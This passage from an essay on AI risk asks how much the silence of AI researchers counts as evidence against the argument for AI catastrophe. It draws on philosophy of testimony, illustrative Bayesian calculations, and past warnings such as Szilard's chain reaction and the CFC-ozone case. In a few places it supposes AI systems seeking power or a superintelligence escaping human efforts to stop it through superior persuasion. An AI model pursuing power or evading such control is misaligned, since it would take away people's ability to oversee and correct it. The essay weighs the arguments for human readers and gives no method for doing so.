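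Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets out five conditions that Goldberg thinks make this kind of reasoning reliable. In plainer words, they are:

1. Somebody makes a habit of reporting on such things.
2. They reliably find out and publish.
3. They have had enough time.
4. You have heard nothing.
5. You would have come across a report if there had been one.

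Victoria, who works in Manhattan, overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim because the New York Times would have reported it, and all five conditions hold. Jim, a white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s, overhears a colleague say that the police keep stopping black drivers for no good reason. He rejects the claim because he thinks the Detroit Free Press would have reported it. In the example, the police really are doing this, and racial injustice has kept Jim from hearing of it. Jim reasons as Victoria does, but he is wrong that his newspaper would have reported it.

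Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) explain in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* that if a source nearly always gives you evidence for a claim when the claim is true, and hardly ever when it is false, then getting no evidence from that source is a good reason to think the claim false.

### Would AI researchers have told us?

For the catastrophe argument, a "report" would be an expert saying in public that the argument is good.

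For a long time, nobody had the job of checking the case for AI catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he concluded that no field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. The risks mix technical and social questions and don't belong naturally to any branch of computer science. AI safety has since become a field with its own researchers, but Ruth isn't one of them, so her silence shouldn't be read as that of someone whose job is to check.

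A newspaper can also call Ottawa to find out whether Canada has declared war. An AI researcher can check whether the steps of the catastrophe argument follow and compare one or two premises with her own experience, but she can't call anyone to find out whether its conclusion is true.

Victoria would expect a report within an hour or so, but academics take much longer over arguments. In 1965, I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Forty-five years later, Chalmers observed in *The Singularity* (2010) that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had still shown little interest in it.

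Researchers who find the case convincing may also stay silent. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalls sensing that some people in machine learning avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. Russell's worried senior colleagues, who spoke to him only in private, fit that description.

The condition that most clearly fails in 2026 is that you have heard nothing. Victoria doesn't need every newspaper in America to cover a war, because one reliable report would be enough. Likewise, the strongest version of the inference, that experts would speak up if the danger were real, needs a whole field to be silent, and Russell, Hinton and Bengio have spoken up. That leaves only a weaker inference from the silence of the many researchers who haven't joined in on either side.

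You also have to be in a position to hear the experts' objections if they have any. Goldberg mentions early research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on people who dismiss reliable reports because their preferred news sources didn't carry them. Someone who reads AI safety forums could easily miss what sceptical researchers say to each other over lunch, and conclude that those researchers have no objections.

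### Silence as agreement

Goldberg has another theory of silence, this one about conversation, and it gives the opposite result when applied to AI researchers. If somebody makes a claim in conversation and you say nothing, he thinks the others are entitled to assume that you accept it, unless they have a particular reason not to. Conversation is cooperative, so keeping quiet about a claim you reject risks misleading people about your opinion and perhaps about the facts. By this rule, a researcher who says nothing when a colleague talks about extinction counts as accepting the catastrophe argument, whereas a sceptic would count the same researcher as rejecting it.

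Goldberg didn't intend his rule for people who merely fail to answer a book. But Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, thinks it fails even for conversations, because people keep quiet for many reasons other than agreement, and silence can express either assent or dissent. Often people are just tired and busy. They also ration their objections, as parents do with teenagers who would otherwise tune them out. They may have less power than the speaker, be shy, or come from a culture that discourages objecting.

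Goldberg treats such cases as exceptions to a default. Lackey replies that exceptions should be unusual, but these happen all the time, and that you usually can't tell which reason applies. She admits she hardly knows when her own family is preoccupied. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, also rejects any universal rule, arguing that some silences don't communicate assent even when none of the usual exceptions applies. The abstract of *Silence Misinterpreted* defends the default by arguing that it helps explain how silencing harms people: others take them to agree when they had no safe way to object. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Goldberg concedes that in ordinary communities speaking up is only a familiar habit, with plenty of exceptions.

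Lackey seems to be right about AI researchers, since "tired and busy" would explain why most of them say nothing. But she also argues that people with high standing have a greater duty to object, because their objections carry further and they risk less by objecting. If researchers roughly live up to that, a famous professor's silence about an argument they know is stronger evidence than a doctoral student's. The professor could easily have called it nonsense, as LeCun did. However, Lackey adds in the abstract of another paper, *The Duty to Object*, that the duty depends partly on what other people do. Once LeCun had objected, a professor who agreed with him could reasonably stay silent.

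### One silence and one rejection

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the catastrophe argument is sound. Researchers ignore most arguments from outside their own work, so say that any one of them would ignore an unsound argument 95% of the time and a sound one 85% of the time. The likelihood ratio of one researcher's silence is 85/95, or about 0.89. The odds in favour fall from 1:9 to 0.89:9, which lowers your estimate from 10% to about 9%.

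Now suppose a researcher examines the argument properly, and that researchers who do this reject 90% of unsound arguments and 30% of sound ones. If she rejects it, the likelihood ratio is 30/90, or a third, and your 10% credence that the argument is sound falls to 3.6%.

| What one researcher does | If the argument is sound | If it is unsound | Your 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 85% | 95% | 9% |
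| Takes it up | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| Examines it and rejects it | 30% | 90% | 3.6% |
| Examines it and accepts it | 70% | 10% | 44% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why silence is such weak evidence. It would take about ten silent researchers to match one considered rejection, and only if all ten had decided independently. If silence counts against an argument, attention must count in its favour, and it counts for more because it is rarer.

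A figure like 15% might come from Goldberg's conditions. Suppose the argument is sound, and a researcher has a 40% chance of looking at it, a 50% chance of then thinking it worth pursuing, and a 75% chance of then doing so in public. Multiplying these gives 15%. If the argument is unsound and only one in six of those who look think it worth pursuing, the result is 5%, with the other chances unchanged. Even if every researcher looked, silence would lower a 10% credence in the argument only to 7.4%, because many would miss a sound argument's merit or keep quiet about it. If the Eiffel Tower collapsed, the chance of hearing nothing within a day might be one in 1,000, so a day's silence would lower a 10% credence that it had collapsed to 0.01%.

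A published rebuttal is harder to weigh than a rejection by someone who was asked to read the argument. If the critic responded because she thought the argument deserved an answer, her choice to respond raises your 10% to 25%, and her rejection lowers it back to 10%. If she responded only because the argument had become popular, her choice isn't evidence either way, and her rejection lowers your 10% to 3.6%.

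People can't decide what to do from the 9% or 3.6% figure alone. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a very crude upper limit of about 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. If the catastrophe argument has a 3.6% chance of being sound, and there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is 0.36%, or 36,000 times Price's limit.

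Price uses this to criticise people who dismiss the risk, including the editors of Nature. But nobody could show that a new technology's risk is as low as 1 in 10 million before building it. Applied strictly, the limit would also require people to examine almost every prediction of doom, including most of those on Ruth's desk. It is more useful as a warning that a small drop in probability, such as from 10% to 9%, is no reason to stop examining a risk.

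### The counterargument nobody had

Karnofsky relied on the experts' silence for years. In 2007 he met people who told him about Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now MIRI. He found its ideas fascinating but felt unqualified to judge them. It mattered most to him that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them. He took this as a sign that there were strong counterarguments he didn't know about, which the experts weren't bothering to give.

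Karnofsky (2012) thought he had found the missing counterargument. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he describes Google Maps as a tool because it shows you the best route but leaves you to decide whether to take it, whereas an agent would act on its own answer. He expected advanced AI to come as tools, as nearly all software had, and a tool has no goal that it could serve by tricking anybody. Friends in technical fields found this intuitive, so he guessed that the experts had something similar in mind. He also listed a "lack of impressive endorsements" among the institute's faults. He thought that, with so much at stake, the institute should have won better support if it argued well.

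If experts had an unstated counterargument, they would presumably mention it once they began discussing the subject, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* prompted that discussion in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message was very close to the institute's, so he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use the distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. After reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015, he decided he had been wrong to guess that experts had hidden counterarguments.

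His account is good evidence that many AI researchers had no refutation ready in 2014. It is weaker evidence that the argument is sound, since people can be right to ignore a claim they can't answer. His informants were mostly friends, and a conference on AI risk attracts researchers who take the risk seriously. He also says his growing fondness for the effective altruism movement made him more inclined to trust arguments that came from it. The tool objection is much weaker now that AI companies sell agents.

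David Krueger describes making the same discovery from inside the field in *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 essay for New Scientist. Before 2012, he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power, but assumed researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years as a researcher himself, he believed the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and turned to narrower tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the worry again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant, although in his experience researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

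Part of this history reflects reasoning as well as habit, because people who had repeatedly seen AI fall short had real evidence that human-level AI was a long way off. Krueger is worried himself, so he may judge his colleagues' reasons harshly. But his impression fits Field's finding that most participants barely knew the term "instrumental convergence".

### Philosophers, journals and the bond market

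Chalmers suspected that academics had neglected the intelligence explosion because it sounded so speculative. He tried to fix this by setting out the argument as numbered premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they denied. This at least got the argument attention, and Chalmers later replied to 26 symposium contributions on his article. Thorstad, a critic, now writes that the idea has had no shortage of advocates.

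The basic argument was still Good's, so its quality can't explain why philosophers answered it in 2012 and not in 1970. They may have answered because a famous colleague had written about it in a journal they read. If so, neither the earlier silence nor the later attention is good evidence of the argument's quality. In any case, Chalmers was mainly arguing that superintelligence will come, which supports only the first premise of the catastrophe argument.

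In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who worry about AI to publish models in refereed journals, as climate scientists do, so that others could check and attack them. Journmodel submissions are a better test than the silence of ordinary researchers, because a referee has to read what the editor sends her. If journals had rejected 100 models of AI catastrophe on their merits, that would be strong evidence against the argument. But if hardly anybody submitted one, the lack of published models isn't evidence that referees found the argument weak. Cowen could still fairly complain that the worried side had passed up a chance to have its work checked. However, a model of AI catastrophe would need to assume some probability that a system seeks power, and putting that assumption in an equation wouldn't make it more likely to be right.

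*AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, uses interest rates rather than peer review to assess predictions about AI. People who expected AI to make everyone enormously rich would borrow now, because they could easily repay later, and people who expected it to kill everyone would see little point in saving. Either expectation should raise long-term interest rates, but in early 2023 rates were too low to suggest that investors expected either outcome within about 30 years.

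Traders at least have a strong motive to find out. In the simplest model, lenders who see a 1% chance each year that everyone will die want about one percentage point more in interest. That annual risk amounts to a 26% chance of extinction over 30 years, and a one-point rise in interest rates would be hard to miss. But a 5% chance spread over 30 years adds less than a fifth of a point, which could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary movements of interest rates. Calm markets are therefore evidence against a large danger soon, but almost no evidence against the 5% chance that was the typical answer in Grace's survey.

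Nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. A trader who expected it could borrow and spend, or profit if other traders came to agree before the catastrophe, but these are weak motives for someone whose bonus depends on this year's results. Traders may also have taken their view of AI from the lack of alarm among AI researchers, in which case citing the bond market as well as the researchers counts the same evidence twice.

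### An excuse that any crank can use

People with an unpopular theory nearly always have an explanation for why experts ignore it, such as that the experts haven't read it, are biased, or fear for their careers. In *Contrarian Excuses* (2009), Robin Hanson warned that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones. He thought honest contrarians should admit this and point to outside signs that tend to go with contrarians being right.

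Velikovsky's supporters complained, often correctly, that his critics hadn't read his book, but he was still wrong that Venus had been a comet. Supporters of bad theories can make this complaint as truthfully as supporters of good ones, so it isn't evidence for a theory. At most, it cancels the evidence that the experts' silence gave against the theory. If one researcher's silence lowered your estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%, learning that she had never come across the argument returns it to 10%, but no higher.

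In 2012, Karnofsky accused the Singularity Institute of a worse excuse. He wrote that when others didn't accept its arguments, it often seemed to blame their inferior rationality instead of re-examining the arguments. Someone who reasons like that can explain away considered rejections as well as silence, so no critic could change their mind.

Yudkowsky argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that a reader who fully understands an argument has less need to ask what experts think of it. If a mathematician tells you that 17 × 23 is 391, you have reason to believe her because she is a mathematician. Once you have done the multiplication yourself, her qualifications no longer matter, because they only indicated that her answer was probably right. Statisticians say that the working "screens off" her authority. Yudkowsky grants that people can seldom check every step of a real argument,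 so authority still provides some evidence.

Ruth's silence, then, counts for almost nothing to a reader who has worked through Carlsmith's premises. An expert who has searched the same premises for a flaw still deserves attention, because she may have noticed something the reader missed. Hinton's signature on the 2023 statement also counts for much less, and the reader now has to judge the reasons behind it. A reader who can't assess the premises still has to rely on other people.

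Neglect also leaves an argument's mistakes uncorrected. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance who was sympathetic to the cause, made this point in talks and interviews around 2020, when he re-examined the classic arguments for AI risk. Few people had examined them closely, and he found gaps that hostile reviewers might have caught years before. A believer who says "if there were a fatal flaw, I would have heard about it by now" is making Jim's mistake. The lack of a known flaw gives us some reason to trust an argument only if people have seriously tried to refute it.

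### Answering the critics

Serious attempts at refutation now exist, but until recently they were rare in journals, as Swoboda and colleagues noted. It would also be too quick to apply the reasoning at the start of this section and conclude that the objections sceptics raise in the media must be weak because scholars rarely wrote them up. Giving an interview is much easier than writing a journal article. Swoboda and colleagues therefore reconstructed three of the objections themselves and tested each one.

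The team judged the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms largely unsupported. California's governor, for example, signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk. Another objection is that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as recklessness and greed, so people should work on those and needn't put much effort into takeover scenarios. The team replied that this advice is empty if every bad decision counts as a human failing, and that people may need to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

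The remaining objection is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. They could decline to build it, refuse it weapons or switch it off. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes a version of this objection, working through the paths by which a rogue superintelligence might cause extinction and judging them unlikely, though not impossible. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligence once it exists, because by Bostrom's definition it would far exceed humans at planning and persuasion. Much of this reply depends on that definition, and a sceptic could accept it and still ask why being better at persuasion would be enough to gain control of power stations and chip factories. One of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so readers may also want a committed sceptic's version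 of the objections.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against the case for AI catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they think people can keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. They have studied the case and can say which steps they reject, so their disagreement is much stronger evidence against it than a colleague's silence.

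The worried side should pass the same test by answering its critics. Its record is better than Karnofsky's complaints might suggest. The institute's director reviewed a draft of his 2012 post and generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or something the institute had not yet answered in clear writing. According to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, the post became the most upvoted article up to then on Less Wrong, the site where many of the institute's supporters gathered, and the institute's staff published two replies. The list of gaps Grace published ten years later also counts in the worried side's favour.

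Individual believers are often as quiet as Ruth. A safety researcher who has never replied to Narayanan and Kapoor may be unable to, or may be busy finishing her own paper. Her silence is weak evidence that they are right, and Ruth's is about equally weak evidence that they have nothing to refute.

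## Compare past warnings that scientists ignored

Scientists have dismissed many warnings, and in some cases we now know whether they were right to. Physicists showed little enthusiasm for the idea behind the atomic bomb, and seismologists tried to ignore a prediction of an earthquake that never came. We can learn about Ruth from such cases only if we know whether the scientists examined the warning before dismissing it.

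### Szilard without an element

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in London. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he thought of a nuclear chain reaction as he crossed Southampton Row. If an atom released two neutrons when one neutron split it, those two would split two more atoms, and the number splitting would keep doubling. About 80 doublings would split the atoms in a kilogram of uranium, although nobody yet knew that uranium was the element to use.

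Rutherford can't have examined this argument, because nobody had thought of it when he spoke. He was judging by the known ways of splitting atoms, which used far more energy than they released. The physicists Szilard approached afterwards did hear the argument but were unimpressed. Patrick Blackett told Szilard he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though he might in Russia. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise £2,000 for experiments. Michael Polanyi thought somebody ought to test the idea, although he later defended scientists' habit of rejecting implausible claims without testing them.

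The doubters had a point, because Szilard couldn't name an element that would work. Beryllium looked promising only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. Indium failed too, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the secret patent he had assigned to it. About two weeks later, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the experiments that revealed that neutrons can split uranium atoms.

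Szilard now thought a bomb might be possible, and he asked Isidor Rabi to warn Enrico Fermi, Rabi's colleague at Columbia University. Fermi replied "Nuts!" and explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%. Rabi objected that 10% isn't remote if you may die of it. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and in March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the extra neutrons. Fermi also tested the idea with his own experiment, within weeks of calling it nuts. According to *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002), Fermi took about two more years to believe that anyone could build a bomb.

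People who worry about AI like this story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes almost straight from Szilard's idea at the street crossing to Fermi's "Nuts!" More than five years passed between the two, and by the end Szilard himself had given up on the idea. Dafoe and Russell instead cite Rutherford's mistake, which supports only the first premise of the catastrophe argument.

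It is hard to show that the physicists' lack of interest did any harm. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, credits Szilard with probably slowing the German bomb project by persuading colleagues to keep results secret, though the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. If Weizmann had found the £2,000, Szilard might have worked through all 92 elements and reached uranium well before the war, when German laboratories could have used the discovery too.

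### A paper that nobody noticed

In 1973 the chemist Sherwood Rowland wanted to know what happened to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. Another scientist had found that the air contained roughly as much of one CFC as factories had ever made, so apparently nothing was removing it. Rowland took up the problem with Mario Molina, who had just joined his laboratory. Rowland (1995) admits in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* that neither of them had significant experience of atmospheric chemistry.

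They worked out that CFCs don't dissolve in rain or react with anything in the lower air. The gases drift about for decades until they rise above most of the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine atoms. Then two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged by the reaction and can repeat it, so a single atom can destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone. Industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

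*Nature* published Molina and Rowland's paper in June 1974, and Rowland (1987) says that it "passed almost unnoticed". In September the American Chemical Society held a press conference, newspapers across the country ran the story, and by late October the National Academy of Sciences had convened a panel. More people had heard the argument by then, but it was no stronger than it had been in June. Anyone who assumed that summer that experts would have spoken up if the ozone layer were in danger would have been wrong.

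Specialists quickly confirmed Rowland and Molina's theory once they looked. In 1975 two teams sent up balloons and found that CFCs thinned out with height just as the two chemists had calculated. History of Information describes a further measurement of ClO, which the first reaction produces, and a 1976 report in which the National Academy found strong support for the theory. Most of the scorn came from industry. DuPont ran a full-page advertisement asking for more facts, and one of its senior officials called the science "pure science fiction", according to *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, by the environmental campaign group EIA. A trade magazine for the aerosol business hinted that Rowland and Molina worked for the KGB.

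Even Rowland and Molina hadn't foreseen how bad the damage would be. In 1985 British scientists reported that October ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen from at least 300 units in the 1960s to below 200, which Rowland calls the greatest surprise of the story. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 onwards prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The UN's weather agency reports that the 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026).

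People often tell this as the story of an ignored warning, but *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) calls it an "immediate global response". The treaty came thirteen years after the paper, which is too long to call immediate, but scientists outside industry ignored the warning for only one summer.

### The famine that many people expected

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by announcing that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. He reasoned that the population was doubling every few decades and farmers couldn't keep up.

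Scientists paid attention to Ehrlich, and many agreed with him. He also became a regular guest on American television. His best-known critic, the economist Julian Simon, had studied the question and argued that people respond to shortages by finding substitutes and better methods. In 1980 the two men bet on whether five metals would become more expensive over the next decade. All five became cheaper when adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

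Harvests, rather than the bet on tungsten, showed that Ehrlich's famine forecast was wrong. Plant breeders had already developed new varieties of wheat and rice, and India's wheat crop roughly doubled between 1965 and 1972. Famines in the 1970s killed people in the low millions, a terrible toll but far below Ehrlich's forecast. Fear of overpopulation also did harm. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure, although it had worried about population growth long before Ehrlich's book.

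### Seismologists who hoped it would go away

Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, said there was a 50% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 would strike New Madrid, Missouri, within a couple of days of 3 December 1990. He thought an unusually strong pull from the Moon and Sun would set it off. New Madrid had suffered three enormous earthquakes in 1811 and 1812, so local people were ready to believe him.

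Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993) report in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* that in May, emergency managers asked the national council that evaluates earthquake predictions to assess this one. The council declined because it considered the prediction scientifically insignificant, as it had most of the 300 predictions it had received since 1977. Many seismologists said nothing because they didn't want to dignify the prediction and hoped interest in it would fade. Others called it worthless, but they spoke mostly to officials and explained themselves poorly to the press.

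That left room for David Stewart, a geophysicist who ran an earthquake centre at a Missouri university. He said that Browning's method deserved serious consideration, and reporters could now present a debate between two schools of thought. The council finally agreed to a full evaluation in September, and its working group wrote one in less than two weeks. The tidal pull in December would be within 1% of the peaks in 1964 and 1982, and no significant earthquake had followed either of those. Browning claimed to have predicted the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, but a recording showed that he had only expected several earthquakes somewhere in the world. The ordinary chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake at New Madrid in any two days was about 1 in 60,000.

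The report came out on 18 October, too late to calm people. Reporters also found that Stewart had backed a psychic's earthquake prediction in 1976, but schools kept announcing closures. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million adding earthquake cover to their insurance, and up to 40,000 of the state's pupils missed school on 3 December. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more struck anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December, although about five would be normal in a period that long.

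The public seems to have been calmer around Memphis, where the university had sent out a rebuttal with its safety leaflets, though Spence and colleagues call this a subjective impression. The seismologists had rejected the warning for sound reasons, which they could defend in detail as soon as somebody asked, so people were wrong to take their silence to mean that the question was open.

### Two fears that physicists checked

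In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and setting off their neighbours until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this couldn't happen, mainly because hot air radiates energy away faster than fusion would supply it. Cegłowski opened his talk on superintelligence with Teller's worry.

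Teller then helped write the detailed answer to his own question. In a Los Alamos report of August 1946, he, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin made assumptions that deliberately favoured ignition and still found that energy losses exceeded gains. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, with losses falling to only 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could reach such temperatures. They also wrote that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed more work. The first atomic bombs had exploded a year before, so the physicists had relied on earlier calculations when they went ahead.

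Good physicists can get such calculations wrong. In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium in the fuel, which they had assumed would hardly react, added to the explosion.

The fear that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would make a black hole was harder to answer than it looked. Some theories allowed the machine to produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once, but nobody had ever seen a black hole evaporate. The usual reassurance, Hut and Rees's argument from cosmic rays, did not settle the question, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass through the planet, whereas one made by two beams colliding head-on could be slow enough for the Earth to capture.

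In 2008, as two opponents of the collider were asking an American court to stop it, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a long paper that took the fear seriously. They assumed that the black holes wouldn't evaporate and calculated how fast they would grow. In some versions of the theory, a black hole would take billions of years to do any damage. In the others it would grow faster, but cosmic rays would also have produced black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Those black holes would have destroyed the white dwarfs that astronomers can see have survived for more than a billion years. The collider has run at high energy since 2010 without any sign of a black hole, and the check took little more than some physicists' time.

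### The bug that everybody fixed

Programmers used to save memory by storing 1965 as 65. In 2000, a computer that read 00 as 1900 would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as minus 65. Anyone could test for the problem by setting a computer's clock forward, so the only serious dispute was over how much would break. The consultant Peter de Jager published a warning called "Doomsday 2000" in 1993. Estimates of what the world then spent on repairs usually range from $300 billion to $600 billion.

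Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer got pregnant women's ages wrong and gave more than 150 of them incorrect results for the risk of Down's syndrome. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy, which prepared late and spent much less, also had little trouble. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from fixes that manufacturers had made for everyone.

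Both sides can explain the quiet New Year, so it is weak evidence for either. A better test would have been to leave copies of important systems unrepaired, run them past midnight and count the failures. People will have the same difficulty judging warnings about AI if companies take precautions and no catastrophe follows.

### What set the true warnings apart

| Warning | Outcome | Was the warner a specialist? | Could people test it beforehand? | Had the doubters examined it? |
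|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | True | New to nuclear physics | Yes, once they had the right element | Rutherford no, Fermi yes |
| CFCs and ozone | True | New to atmospheric chemistry | Yes, step by step | Most scientists hadn't noticed it |
| Mass famine | False | A biologist, but not a crop scientist | Hardly | Simon had |
| New Madrid earthquake | False | No | Yes, against past tides | Yes, but they published late |
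| Burning atmosphere | False | Yes | By calculation | Yes |
| Black holes | False | Mostly not | Yes, by looking at old stars | Yes |
| Year 2000 bug | Disputed | Yes | Yes, by changing a clock | Some had |

Everyone who gave a warning, right or wrong, proposed a mechanism, so the details of the mechanism were more informative than its existence. Rowland and Molina relied on reactions that chemists had measured in the laboratory. Browning relied on tidal forces, which had not caused earthquakes on earlier dates when they were similarly strong. Ehrlich did not account for plant breeders' work to raise crop yields.

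Credentials were an unreliable guide to which warnings were sound. Szilard, Rowland and Molina were newcomers to the fields they disrupted, while Teller was a leading expert whose fear was groundless. Someone who listened only to specialists would have rightly dismissed Browning's warning, but would also have dismissed the warning about the ozone layer.

It mattered whether competent people had checked a warning. Before they did, both true and false warnings met with silence, as we would expect if silence is weak evidence. Afterwards, the specialists were right about fission, ozone, New Madrid, the atmosphere and the black holes. Five famous cases can't show how often specialists are right after checking, and they were wrong about the hydrogen bomb of 1954. But the cases suggest asking what a sceptic has checked before asking how eminent she is.

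Like Blackett, Ruth has heard the outline of an argument, finds it far-fetched and has tested nothing. Blackett was right that Szilard had no element that would sustain a chain reaction, but he would have been a poor guide to whether one existed. A sceptic who wanted to show that AI is safe, as Giddings and Mangano did for the collider, would have a harder job. Giddings and Mangano could point to stars that had already survived the danger, whereas nobody knows of a civilisation that has lived alongside superintelligent machines.

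### A checklist for Cassandras

In Greek myth, Cassandra could foresee disasters but nobody believed her. In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence firm, try to explain how to recognise a Cassandra in time. According to a 2017 review in Shelf Awareness, the book has seven case studies of warnings that proved accurate, including Harry Markopolos's attempts to tell American regulators that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud.

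Big Think gives the four headings of their checklist as the warner, the audience, the predicted event and the critics. A promising warner is a proven expert who argues from data, feels personally responsible and is often anxious or hard to get on with. In the audience, the people in charge have other priorities, or nobody is sure whose job it is to act. The predicted event tends to sound outlandish or to have no precedent. The critics often have a professional stake in being right, or say that this isn't the time to deal with the problem.

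The second half of the book applies the checklist to present dangers, and its chapter on AI treats Yudkowsky as a possible Cassandra. He fits some of the checklist well, since his prediction sounds outlandish and many of his critics build AI for a living. He fits less well on data. According to MIT News, Clarke told an audience at MIT that real Cassandras show their figures to other experts and say "prove me wrong". Markopolos could do that with Madoff's reported profits, but nobody has figures on how a superintelligence behaves.

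The larger problem is how Clarke and Eddy derived the list. Big Think describes them as sifting through history for past Cassandras, so they began with people who had been right and looked for what those people shared. A likelihood ratio requires knowing how common a trait is among false warnings as well as true ones. Suppose that 90% of true warnings come from anxious experts with data. If 10% of false warnings do too, the ratio is 9 and the trait is very useful, but if 75% do, the ratio is 1.2 and the trait is nearly worthless. We can't estimate the rate among false warnings from the seven successes.

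Ehrlich would have scored well because he was a professor, had population figures, and plainly felt responsible for humanity's future, and because his best-known critic was an economist with a rival theory. Rowland and Molina might have lost points for working outside their field. Lack of precedent is an even weaker sign, since the fears that the atmosphere would catch fire or that a collider would destroy the Earth also had no precedent.

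In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor thinks that Clarke and Eddy are better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but doubts that they have explained how they do it. They may have good judgment that their checklist fails to capture. Even so, Clarke goes too far in *Cultivating Cassandras* when he calls the experts behind today's warnings "very likely to be right", because a set of cases with no false alarms can't support that claim.

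### The warnings nobody remembers

Other collections include failures. For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), a researcher looked for people who had acted on a severe and complicated threat decades ahead, with little support from other scientists and no way to learn whether their efforts were working. He spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads, which came from internet searches, friends and a bounty for good suggestions. None scored higher than Szilard's 7.24 out of 10. The effort against antibiotic resistance came closest, at 7.11.

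The scores measure how early people acted and how little help they had, regardless of whether the threat was real. *The Population Bomb* got 5.99, slightly more than the Year 2000 bug. The survey's most useful finding is that even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback usually had something to learn from. Planners for Hurricane Katrina, for example, had earlier hurricanes. AI Impacts suggests that people working on AI risk may get more feedback than they expect, or else that AI is an unusual case.

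Any list of ignored warnings depends on what people remember. Carl Shulman, a researcher who helped draw up a list of long-range predictions, made this point in a comment on the Less Wrong post *Can we know what to do about AI*. Many of the predictions were famous only because they had come true or had a large effect, so the share of successes on the list is weak evidence about predictions in general.

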